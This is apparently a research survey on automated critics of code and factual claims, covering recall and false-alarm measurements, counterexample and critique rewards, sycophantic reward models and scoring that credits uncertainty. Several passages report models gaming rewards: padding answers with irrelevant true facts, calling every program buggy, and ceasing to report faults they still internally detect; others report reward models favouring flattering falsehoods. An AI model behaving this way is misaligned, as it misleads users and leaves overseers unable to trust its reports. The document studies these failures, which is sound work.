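The critics read the task, the visible tests and the program, then reported any problems and graded each one as blocking or advisory. A program counted as flagged if the critic graded at least one problem as blocking. All the critics were general-purpose language models given a prompt, so the results don't show what a specially trained critic could do.

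Dong is also a single researcher testing his own system, CrossAudit. An AI agent based on Claude designed and ran the experiments under his direction, another model reviewed the reports, and no human rated anything. But the experiments identified faulty programs by running them, and Dong registered nearly all of the plans in advance.

### More readings and different critics

The earlier example used the results of CrossAudit's default critic, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose recall rose from 10.7% with one reading to 30.0% with eight. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching any faulty program, eight readings would have caught

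$$1 - (1 - 0.107)^8 \approx 60\%$$

of them. The actual figure is half of that because some faults are much harder for this model than others, and repeated readings often flag the same programs again. The eighth reading still added 1.9 points, so further readings would probably catch a few more.

The false-alarm rate also rises, from about 4.5% with one reading to 16.0% with eight. Correct programs outnumbered faulty ones by about eight to one among those that passed the visible tests. If the false-alarm rate in the sample holds for all 910 correct programs, eight readings would flag 33 faulty programs and about 146 correct ones, a precision of 18%. A single reading would have a precision of 22% but would miss nine in ten of the faulty programs.

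Dong also varied the model, the instructions and the rule for flagging. The last column of the table subtracts the false-alarm rate from recall.

| Critic | What counts as a flag | Readings | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | blocking problem | 1 | 10.7% | 4.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | blocking problem | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | any problem | 8 | 34.5% | 19.3% | 15 |
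| GPT-5.6 Terra, extra instruction | blocking problem | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | blocking problem | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | any problem | 8 | 59.1% | 34.0% | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | blocking problem | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% | 22 |
| Terra, Haiku and Astra pooled | blocking problem | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% | 12 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 4 of the 110 faulty programs when a problem had to be blocking, but 65 when any problem counted. It apparently detected something wrong in many programs but did not rate it as serious. Comparing it with Terra only under the blocking rule would make it look almost unable to find bugs. Sonnet also ran at a setting that removes most randomness from its answers, so its later readings repeated the earlier ones and added 3.0 points to recall, compared with 19.3 for Terra. The comparison therefore reflects the models' settings as well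 as their abilities.

There is better evidence that a stronger critic helps. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty programs than Terra did, at about the same false-alarm rate. The 95% interval for this advantage is wide, from 2.9 to 21.3 points, and Dong did not plan the comparison in advance.

The extra instruction, to look for what the visible tests do not cover, doubled recall over eight readings and more than doubled false alarms. It is less clear whether it led to better programs. When Haiku revised its programs once in response to the critiques, the instruction raised the share that passed the hidden tests by 5.4 percentage points, but the interval, from −0.9 to 12.1, includes zero.

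The wording of the task also had a large effect. In another experiment, Terra checked programs for SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps. When the prompt opened with the whole research problem, eight readings flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. Terra flagged some correct programs because the code for one step did not solve the whole problem. When the prompt presented the single step as the task, the figures for the same programs fell to 72.8% and 36.0%.

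Terra also didn't always identify the actual fault. Dong kept the full text of one of Terra's readings of the 110 faulty programs. In it, Terra reported problems in nine programs but described the real failure in only five to seven of those, depending on how two raters' judgements are combined.

Like Venkat and Anjali's checker, Terra did far better on planted faults than on natural ones. In eight readings, it flagged 90 of the 92 programs with a planted fault but only 33 of the 110 naturally faulty programs. It also flagged 11 of the 92 unaltered originals. The planted and natural faults come from different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

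### Tasks that leave the answer open

Some programs fail hidden tests although they do what the task asks. Suppose a task asks for the position of the largest number in a list. For the list 3, 7, 7, both the second and third positions fit the description, but the hidden test accepts only one. A program that returns the other counts as faulty, even though the description gives a critic no reason to flag it.

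This may explain many of the misses in Dong's experiment. Terra, Haiku and Astra, the first three model families he tried, failed to flag 57 of the 110 faulty programs in any of their twenty readings. Two models later rated these 57 programs and agreed that for 44 of them (77%), the description doesn't determine the result the hidden tests expect.

The rating was post hoc, and neither rater was independent. One was the agent that ran the study and knew the earlier labels, and the other was Astra, whose misses helped define the group. An earlier rating had attributed most of the misses to edge cases that the visible tests don't cover. The later rating does have some outside support. Richter and Papadakis had separately named twelve MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of these are among the tasks with faulty programs, and Dong's two raters called nine of the eleven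 open.

The 77% would mean little if the descriptions were open just as often for the programs the critics caught. A third model rated both groups by a slightly different rule. It rated the description as open for 38 of the 57 missed programs (67%) and 23 of the 53 caught ones (43%).

These counts also give the pooled critics' recall for each kind of task. The critics flagged 23 of the 61 failing programs with open descriptions (38%) and 30 of the other 49 failing programs (61%). They also flagged 36% of correct programs, so on the open tasks they could barely tell failing programs from passing ones. These figures are rough, because the third model gave contradictory ratings to 4 of the 11 programs it rated twice.

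Dong tested the explanation more directly by changing the descriptions. For each of 32 missed programs, Dong gave a model some of the inputs on which the program failed, without the expected results, and had it add one rule to the description. The critic then correctly diagnosed nine programs, compared with none under the original description and none with filler text of the same length added. In the other 23 cases, the added rule contradicted the hidden tests. The nine successes come from only five tasks, so the improvement could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$).

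A recall of 30% therefore partly reflects the benchmark. But users also write requests that can be read in more than one way, so a critic will encounter such tasks outside benchmarks. The most it can do then is point out the ambiguity.

### Paying a model for counterexamples

Developers can also train critics on test results instead of the human rankings that OpenAI used for CriticGPT. In *CodeRL* (2022), a small critic learned to predict whether a program would pass its tests, fail one, crash or fail to compile. A counterexample, an input that makes the program give the wrong result, is more useful than such a prediction because a developer can run it.

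In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to either declare a program correct or call it buggy and give a counterexample. A counterexample earned a reward only if a reference solution ran on that input and the program returned a different output, crashed or took too long. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward, even if the program was buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately didn't check these answers with the hidden tests, which would have exposed the wrong ones, so that each buggy program stands in for one whose bug the tests miss.

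They made the buggy programs by changing solutions to MBPP tasks in one place, for example by swapping a comparison operator or shifting a constant by one. They kept only changes that made a hidden test fail, which left 7,358 buggy programs. In one of them, a function for the $n$th term of an arithmetic progression computes $a + (n-2)d$ instead of $a + (n-1)d$. The input $a = 1$, $n = 5$, $d = 2$ is a valid counterexample because the function returns 7 instead of 9.

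Let $b$ be the reward for "correct", $r$ the reward for a valid counterexample, and $p$ the share of the model's counterexamples on buggy programs that are valid. On a buggy program, searching for the bug pays better on average when

$$pr > b, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the two models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, started with $p = 0.735$. With $b = 0.3$, a valid counterexample must earn more than 0.41.

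The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a policy gradient method that compares each answer with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. If $k$ of $n$ answers about a buggy program say "correct" and the rest attempt a counterexample, their expected leads over the group average are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

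Every group with both kinds of answer therefore pushes the model towards whichever kind has the higher average reward. If all the answers are "correct" verdicts, there is nothing to compare them with, so a model that has stopped searching for bugs gets no signal to start again.

Half of the training programs were correct, and this raises the reward a counterexample needs. On a correct program no counterexample is valid, so claiming a bug earns nothing. A model that can't tell the two kinds of program apart earns $b$ for saying "correct" and only $pr/2$ on average for claiming a bug, so $pr/b$ would have to be above 2. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a general condition for a training step to make the model call more buggy programs buggy:

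$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted towards programs where the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ measures how much the correct programs shift the model's verdict on buggy ones towards "correct". Measurements on both models put the threshold near $pr/b = 2.1$ at the start of training. As the model becomes sure about the correct programs, $\kappa$ shrinks and the threshold falls towards 1.

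The following results are for 337 buggy and 337 correct programs from tasks the models had not trained on. The models trained for 100 steps, except for Phi-3.5-mini at a ratio of 1.25, which trained for 200.

| $pr/b$ | Qwen: recall | Qwen: false-alarm rate | Phi: recall | Phi: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 20% | 65% | 26% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 3% | 49% | 6% |
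| 2 | 74% | 21% | 66% | 22% |
| 3 | 93% | 55% | 87% | 48% |

At a ratio of 0.95, both models almost stopped reporting bugs. At 1.25, recall first fell to 0% for Qwen and 7% for Phi, and it was still recovering when training ended. This fits the theory, since 1.25 is below the initial threshold but above 1. At a ratio of 3, the models found most of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy.

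The payoff mainly changed how readily the models reported a bug. Recall minus the false-alarm rate rose from 46 points before training to 53 at a ratio of 2 for Qwen, and from 39 to 44 for Phi. The share of counterexamples that were valid rose somewhat, from 73% to 80% for Qwen and from 71% to 77% for Phi. In a shorter run at a ratio of 1.25 without any correct programs, Qwen learned to call every program buggy, including correct ones.

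Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether checking the evidence matters, using logic puzzles instead of code. They rewarded some models for valid refutations of false claims and others at random, with the same average reward at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, all four models whose refutations were checked reported fewer false claims at first, then recovered to reporting rates of 68 to 85%. All four models with random rewards ended at 1% or less. Checking helped because the models got better at writing valid refutations, which increased the average reward for refuting.

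In ten models that had stopped refuting false claims on these puzzles, a simple classifier could still distinguish true claims from false ones using the models' internal activations. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted the classifier before training and did not change it afterward. A critic that reports no fault may still have detected one and learned that reporting it isn't rewarded.

The code results are less certain than the theory behind them, because each comes from a single run with a small model. Each bug is also a change in only one place, which is probably easier to expose than many natural errors. However, larger models are much better at finding counterexamples. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested general models as judges of solutions to programming olympiad problems. On the harder set, counterexamples from Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared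 with 53.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model.

Even these judges rejected many correct programs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 68% of them, though about 92% of the programs it accepted were correct. GPT-5.5 accepted 80% of the correct programs, with nearly the same precision. A developer who has a reference solution can avoid these false alarms by rejecting a program only if its output on a proposed counterexample differs from the reference solution's. Without a reference solution, someone still has to decide what the right output is.

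### Rewarding critiques that lead to a fix

A counterexample shows that a program fails but not why. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded critics for explanations that helped a model repair its code.

1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model writes a solution to a programming problem.
2. The critic, which started from the same model, reads the problem and the solution without any test results. It writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict.
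3. The original model revises its solution using the critique.
4. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

GRPO compares several critiques of the same solution. If the revisions based on those critiques all pass or all fail the tests, the critic learns nothing from that problem. Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned the critic on critiques from a model that was given the test results.

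Xie and colleagues report how many problems in CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. The last two columns show these counts as shares of the first solutions that were wrong and right, respectively. Without a critique, 7.9% of solutions pass.

| Critic | Pass after revision | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
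|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen without training | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Qwen after fine-tuning | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| Qwen after reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 5.3% | 26% |
| Trained Qwen, five rounds | 16.2% | 10.0% | 11% |

Advice from the trained critic and from GPT-4o led to about the same number of fixes, but the trained critic's advice broke fewer than half as many correct solutions. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning therefore came from less harmful criticism of correct code. The trained critic also helped a model it had not trained with, raising GPT-4o's pass rate from 20.6% to 23.0% in one round.

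But a successful revision doesn't prove that the critic found the bug. The reward is the same whether the critique names the faulty line, recommends a different algorithm, or prompts a second attempt that happens to work. When a solution failed completely, the critiques in the fine-tuning stage suggested starting from scratch. Revised programs also resembled the originals less after reinforcement learning, with an average similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.48 for the untrained critic. Some of the fixes were probably rewrites that removed the bug whether or not the critic had found it.

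Xie and colleagues measured how well the critic judged whether programs were correct, using an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over passing and failing programs. Fine-tuning raised the score from 61.2 to 68.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.1. Nearly all of the improvement in revised code came during reinforcement learning, so that stage made the critic's advice much more useful while barely improving its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

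The critic can also correctly identify a bug but get no reward because the other model can't fix it. And a revision can pass more tests while getting worse in another respect. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, the critic raised the pass rate from 30.5% to 33.2%, but the share of programs that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%.

Why a critique helps may not matter to a developer who only wants working code. It matters more to someone using the critique to choose between two answers, because advice to start again with another algorithm doesn't identify what is wrong with the program. To measure diagnosis directly, researchers would have to ask raters whether each critique identifies a known fault, as McAleese and colleagues did for CriticGPT.

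*Critique-Coder* (2025) rewarded a model for judging solutions correctly, without requiring it to revise them. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of these judgements and ordinary coding problems scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than one trained only to write code. Training on judgements alone gave worse results than training only on coding problems. These scores measure how well the model writes programs, so they don't show how many bugs it would catch in someone else's code.

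### When the tests are wrong

Tests can reject correct programs, but all of these methods treat the test results as the truth. Dong excluded two tasks because the benchmark's own solutions failed the hidden tests. He also cites an expert audit of SciCode by Hu and colleagues, which found contradictory task descriptions, reference answers that nobody could reproduce, and tolerances so tight that they rejected correct solutions. Xie and colleagues removed more than 7,000 of 26,443 training problems, partly because of malformed tests.

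When hidden tests reject correct programs, they lower a critic's measured recall. Suppose that 100 programs fail their tests, but 40 of them are correct. A critic that flags 60% of the faulty programs and 15% of the correct ones will flag $36 + 6 = 42$ programs. Its measured recall is 42%, although it caught 60% of the faulty programs. If the critic improved by no longer flagging any correct programs, its measured recall would fall to 36%.

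In training, the same mistakes would reward invented bugs. If a test expects the wrong value, a critic can earn a reward only by persuading the other model to produce that value, not by correctly approving the program. When a task is underspecified, the critic can learn to guess the test author's habits, such as returning the first of two equal results, and present them as requirements. Rewards for counterexamples have a related weakness. Bottman and Oblomkov's check accepts any input on which the program and the reference differ, even if the task doesn't specify the correct output for that input.

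Tests can also be too weak and let faulty programs pass. Under the older tests alone, all 110 faulty programs in Dong's experiment would have counted as correct, and every real bug a critic found in them would have counted as a false alarm. The hidden tests probably miss some bugs as well. To check, Dong had Terra read the 150 correct programs again, and it flagged 20 of them. In two cases, the critique mentioned an input that the hidden tests don't cover and on which the program differed from the reference solution. In nine cases, the program matched the reference solution on every input mentioned, and the other nine critiques gave no usable input. So a few of the apparent false alarms may be real bugs, but there is no sign that most are.

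Developers who lack good tests can have a model write them, but these tests can be wrong too. Dong tried to filter out wrong tests by generating more tests and keeping a failure only if the program also failed most of them. Wrong tests still caused 12.2% of the remaining failures, far above the 2% limit he had set in advance. Among programs that had already passed the visible tests, the figure was 6 of 33.

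## Detecting false factual claims

A false factual claim can't be exposed by running it on the right input, as a faulty program can. To reject the claim that the alpha cells of the pancreas release insulin, a detector must either have learned in training that beta cells release it or look it up.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most automatic fact-checkers for long answers follow the procedure that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a search engine finds evidence on each, and a language model labels each claim as supported or unsupported. The score is usually the share of supported claims, called factual precision. VeriScore, a checker from 2024 that searches the web through Google, works this way. Suppose it receives this answer:

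> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and, for the same work, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She died in Paris in 1934.

The answer contains two errors. Curie's prizes were for different work, the physics prize for research on radiation and the chemistry prize for the discovery of radium and polonium, and she died in a sanatorium in the French Alps. Splitting the answer carefully gives seven claims: her birthplace, her birth year, the two prizes, the statement that both were for the same work, and the place and year of her death. Five are true, so the score should be 71%.

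The split itself can hide an error. If it produces only "Curie shared the physics prize in 1903" and "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911", the false link between them is lost and the score rises to 83%. Errors about causes, order and comparison are especially easy to lose this way because they lie in the connection between two true statements.

The search can also return the wrong evidence. Pages about Curie and Paris describe her career and her tomb in the Panthéon, and a model that takes these as evidence that she died there raises the score to 100%. For a little-known person, the search is more likely to find nothing, so a claim can be true and still count as unsupported.

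A judge may mislabel a claim even when it has the right evidence. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges a reference answer to grade against, then swapped it for a different one. The judges graded less accurately when the new reference contradicted what they had learned in training, but almost as accurately as with the original when it matched. So a judge trained before a country changed presidents might reject the up-to-date answer even with a current source in its prompt.

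The score gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong birth year lowers it as much as a wrong drug dose. It also ignores omissions, so an answer with one true claim scores as high as an answer with fifty true ones.

### Reward models and flattering falsehoods

Reward models usually score an answer without searching for information. On RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, they often ranked true answers above false ones, but few of those questions lead towards the false answer the way a question from a user with a false belief does.

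*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 with prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each agreeing answer was the one that another reward model had scored highest out of 4,096. The 95% figure is also partly due to how little a bare correction offers the reader.

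They then used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from a model prompted to agree with users. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers still agreed with the false belief. A perfect detector would have reduced this to about 25%, because in those cases none of the answers was truthful.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions of fact, reasoning and arithmetic. For each reward model, they kept only the questions where it scored the right answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to each one.

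| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Skywork-Llama-8B is the reward model that scored 84.6% on RewardBench 2's factuality questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, it still preferred that answer on almost a third of the questions it otherwise ranked correctly, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Some of the effect may come from changing the prompt at all, because the model's accuracy also fell from 100% to 89% when the user suggested the *right* answer, which flattery can't explain.

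Shapira and colleagues showed that selection strengthens a reward model's preference for answers that agree with the user. On questions where the reward model gave agreeing answers the higher average score, best-of-N picked them more often as $N$ grew, and on the other questions it picked them less often. The researchers also derived the smallest change to the trained policy that would keep training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. This change amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the user's belief is false and the answer endorses it. But to apply the penalty, a developer must already know which beliefs are false.

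The source of this preference is less clear. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a weaker pattern across three preference datasets. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate.

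Sycophancy can also predate preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it after each training stage of three open models. One of the paper's three tests counts how often a model gives up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects. Before preference training, the models did this 51% to 61% of the time. Preference training lowered the rate by 5 to 6 points in two models and raised it by 3 in the third. Across all three tests, it increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. These models learned from preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the result doesn't directly test one. It does fit Sharma and colleagues' point about Claude 2 that if a reward model had strongly penalized sycophancy, training should have removed it, wherever it came from.

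### Confident falsehoods

Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models treat expressions of doubt by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. Ideally, a reward model with knowledge of the subject would rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct ones, hedged wrong ones, and direct wrong ones. All five models instead ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

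This bias is fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct answers, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed this direction from the activations before the model computed its score. Afterwards, each reward model still preferred direct answers on questions it ranked correctly, but preferred hedged answers on questions it got wrong. The average RewardBench 2 score stayed at 70.1%.

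The same method did not work for flattery, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones. A user's suggestion is often useful evidence about the answer, and the reward models apparently do not represent whether the user suggested an answer separately from whether it is likely to be right.

### When the judge doesn't know the answer

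A judge is likely to miss errors about facts it gets wrong itself. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven judges answered questions and then marked other models' answers to the same questions as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached an F1 score of 90.8 on questions it had answered correctly and 35.3 on those it had answered wrongly. All eleven judges showed a large gap between the two.

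Much of this gap comes from the measure. The F1 score here measures how well a judge accepts correct answers, so it depends on the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, whether or not it knows the subject. Its F1 score is 93 on easy questions, where 85% of the answers are correct, and 48 on hard ones, where 20% are correct, even though it is equally good at spotting errors in both groups.

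Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Their judges assessed correct answers more accurately than wrong ones, whether or not they had solved the question themselves. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. On individual questions, answering correctly was only weakly linked to judging correctly. Lack of knowledge probably lowers recall, but a general tendency to accept answers also lowers it, even on questions the judge can solve.

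Giving each judge its own answer as a reference raised the correlation between judges' accuracy at answering questions and their accuracy at grading by an average of 0.35. That makes it easier to choose a judge, because how well it answers questions then predicts how well it grades. But a judge that grades against its own answers will tend to reject correct answers wherever its own are wrong.

Adding a second model helps less than one might hope. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models tend to make the same mistakes, and more so if they are accurate or come from the same developer. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

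$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. About half of these unanimous mistakes consisted of seeing a contradiction where there was none. A panel can therefore agree on a false alarm as well as on a missed error.

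### Checking reports and data against sources

A detector that has the source can check a claim against it instead of relying on recall. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* includes two studies that compare ordinary software checks with GPT-5.6 Terra on this task. Both use planted errors, and Terra read every item four times.

For the first study, Dong built a small report around each of 74 correct scientific programs. Each report contained a log of the program's output, a results file and a text stating the numbers, and had a clean version and a faulty one. In 49 of the faulty versions, the documents disagreed with each other. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value into all three documents, either a thousand times too large or off by 5%. A software check traced each number in the text to the passage it came from.

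In the second study, Terra and another software check looked for errors in 280 excerpts from tables of scientific measurements. Half contained a planted fault, such as mixed units or swapped columns. Dong had written the software's rules from the tables' documentation before creating the excerpts.

| Material | Detector | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that disagree with their sources | source check | 49 of 49 | 0 of 74 |
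| Reports with a consistent false value | source check | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 |
| Reports with a consistent false value | Terra | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables | rule-based check | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| Data tables | Terra | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Data tables | either | 112 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The source check found every inconsistency and none of the consistent falsehoods, because it only tests whether documents agree. Claim-by-claim checking has the same limit when the pages it finds all repeat an error. Terra found most of the consistent falsehoods by working out the result from the program. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Its reasoning about the fault was sound in 21 of the 23 cases, and in the other two it reached the right verdict through a wrong calculation.

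The 16% false-alarm rate on reports includes some flags that were correct. Dong read all twelve flags on supposedly clean reports and found that eight pointed to real defects he had introduced by accident, such as a unit label that contradicted the program's documentation. The other four were mistakes by Terra, a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

The two detectors found different faults in the data tables. Terra noticed that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. The value was in the wrong unit, and the software had no rule for this error. But Terra found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled a column, because finding these faults requires comparing many rows. Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the same tables, flagged 67 of the 140 clean ones. For at least 48 of those, it made a claim that the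 file contradicted, such as a wrong row count.

Natural errors again look harder to detect, though the tasks differ. Dong cites Son and colleagues (2025), who tested models on errors in scientific manuscripts that were serious enough for a published correction. No model exceeded 21.1% recall or 6.1% precision. He also cites Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), who found that the best models detected 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code.

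### Rewards for factual precision

A developer can use a claim-by-claim checker as the reward in training. The checker must be fast because training produces many answers. VeriScore, one such checker, originally took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

The score measures precision, so a model can raise it by leaving out claims it is less sure of. If a model makes 40 claims and 30 are true, its precision is 75%. If it keeps only the 10 claims it is surest of, its precision may reach 100%, but the reader loses 20 true facts. Penalizing short answers is not enough to prevent gaming, because a model can add true facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration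 law.

They therefore combined three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number the checker finds supported. The first term is almost the precision, but the added 1 means that an answer with a single true claim gets only 0.5. The second term rewards detail. The third is $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise.

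The first term shows when an extra claim pays. If the checker will support the claim with probability $p$, adding it raises the expected score only if

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

When 29 of a response's 40 claims are supported, adding another claim raises the expected reward only if that claim is more than 71% likely to be supported. The reward therefore discourages a useful detail that is 60% likely to be supported and encourages a platitude that is 95% likely to be. The detail term lowers the threshold to 62% at $\lambda = 0.1$, but it doesn't distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

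Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
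| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| RL, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| RL, precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| RL, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| RL, all three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| RL, all three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Fine-tuning raised precision by 11 points, but, as expected, the answers lost a quarter of their supported claims. Reinforcement learning on precision alone did not shorten the answers in this way, but it made them less relevant. With the detail term added, the model filled its answers with true but general statements, which raised both factual scores but made the answers even less relevant. Judged only on precision and detail, this version was the best, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time.

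The version of the reward with precision and relevance avoided both problems. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, while supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0. This is good evidence that such a reward can improve accuracy without losing detail, at least as a checker measures them.

No person verified the claims. Chen and colleagues used different language models in the checkers for training and evaluation, but both checkers follow the same procedure and search the same web. Suppose the checker labels 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones as supported. The measured rise in precision from 45.0% to 68.1% would then correspond to a larger true rise, from 36% to 69%. But if the false claims left after training were mainly ones that are hard to refute, and the checker labeled 40% of them as supported, true precision after training would be only 56%.

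Other factuality rewards check different things. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes one that checks every sentence of a model's reasoning against supplied evidence and combines the result with a reward for the correct final answer. This could penalize a right answer reached through a false statement. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts prepared for each question before training, so the reward needs no live search. It adds a preference reward model's score to keep the answers readable and a penalty for excessive length to discourage padding. The preference score may bring back the biases that Fein and colleagues measured.

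### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Training with GRPO under the same scoring also favors guessing. If even one guess in a group of sampled answers is right, "I don't know" scores below the group average, so training makes it less likely.

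*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues want to change how such benchmarks are scored instead of adding separate tests for hallucination, because developers would still compete on the existing benchmarks.

Exams with negative marking show how the scoring could change. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains by answering only if

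$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > t$$

At a confidence threshold of $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. The examiner can set $t$ higher for medical advice than for trivia.

A second option is to have the model output its confidence $c$ as a number between 0 and 1, and to give it $z - (c-z)^2$ points, where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected score is highest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore scores higher both by being right more often and by reporting its confidence accurately. Without the first $z$, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of zero.

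Both rules depend on the grader recognising wrong answers. Suppose a detector applies the 3-point penalty to every answer it flags, and flags 10% of the correct ones. If it catches 60% of the wrong ones, guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" when the model is more than 70% confident, close to the intended threshold of 75%. If it catches 30%, the threshold falls to 25%. If it catches fewer than 25%, even a wrong answer scores higher on average than "I don't know", so the model should always guess.

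## Critics at work on production data and real code changes

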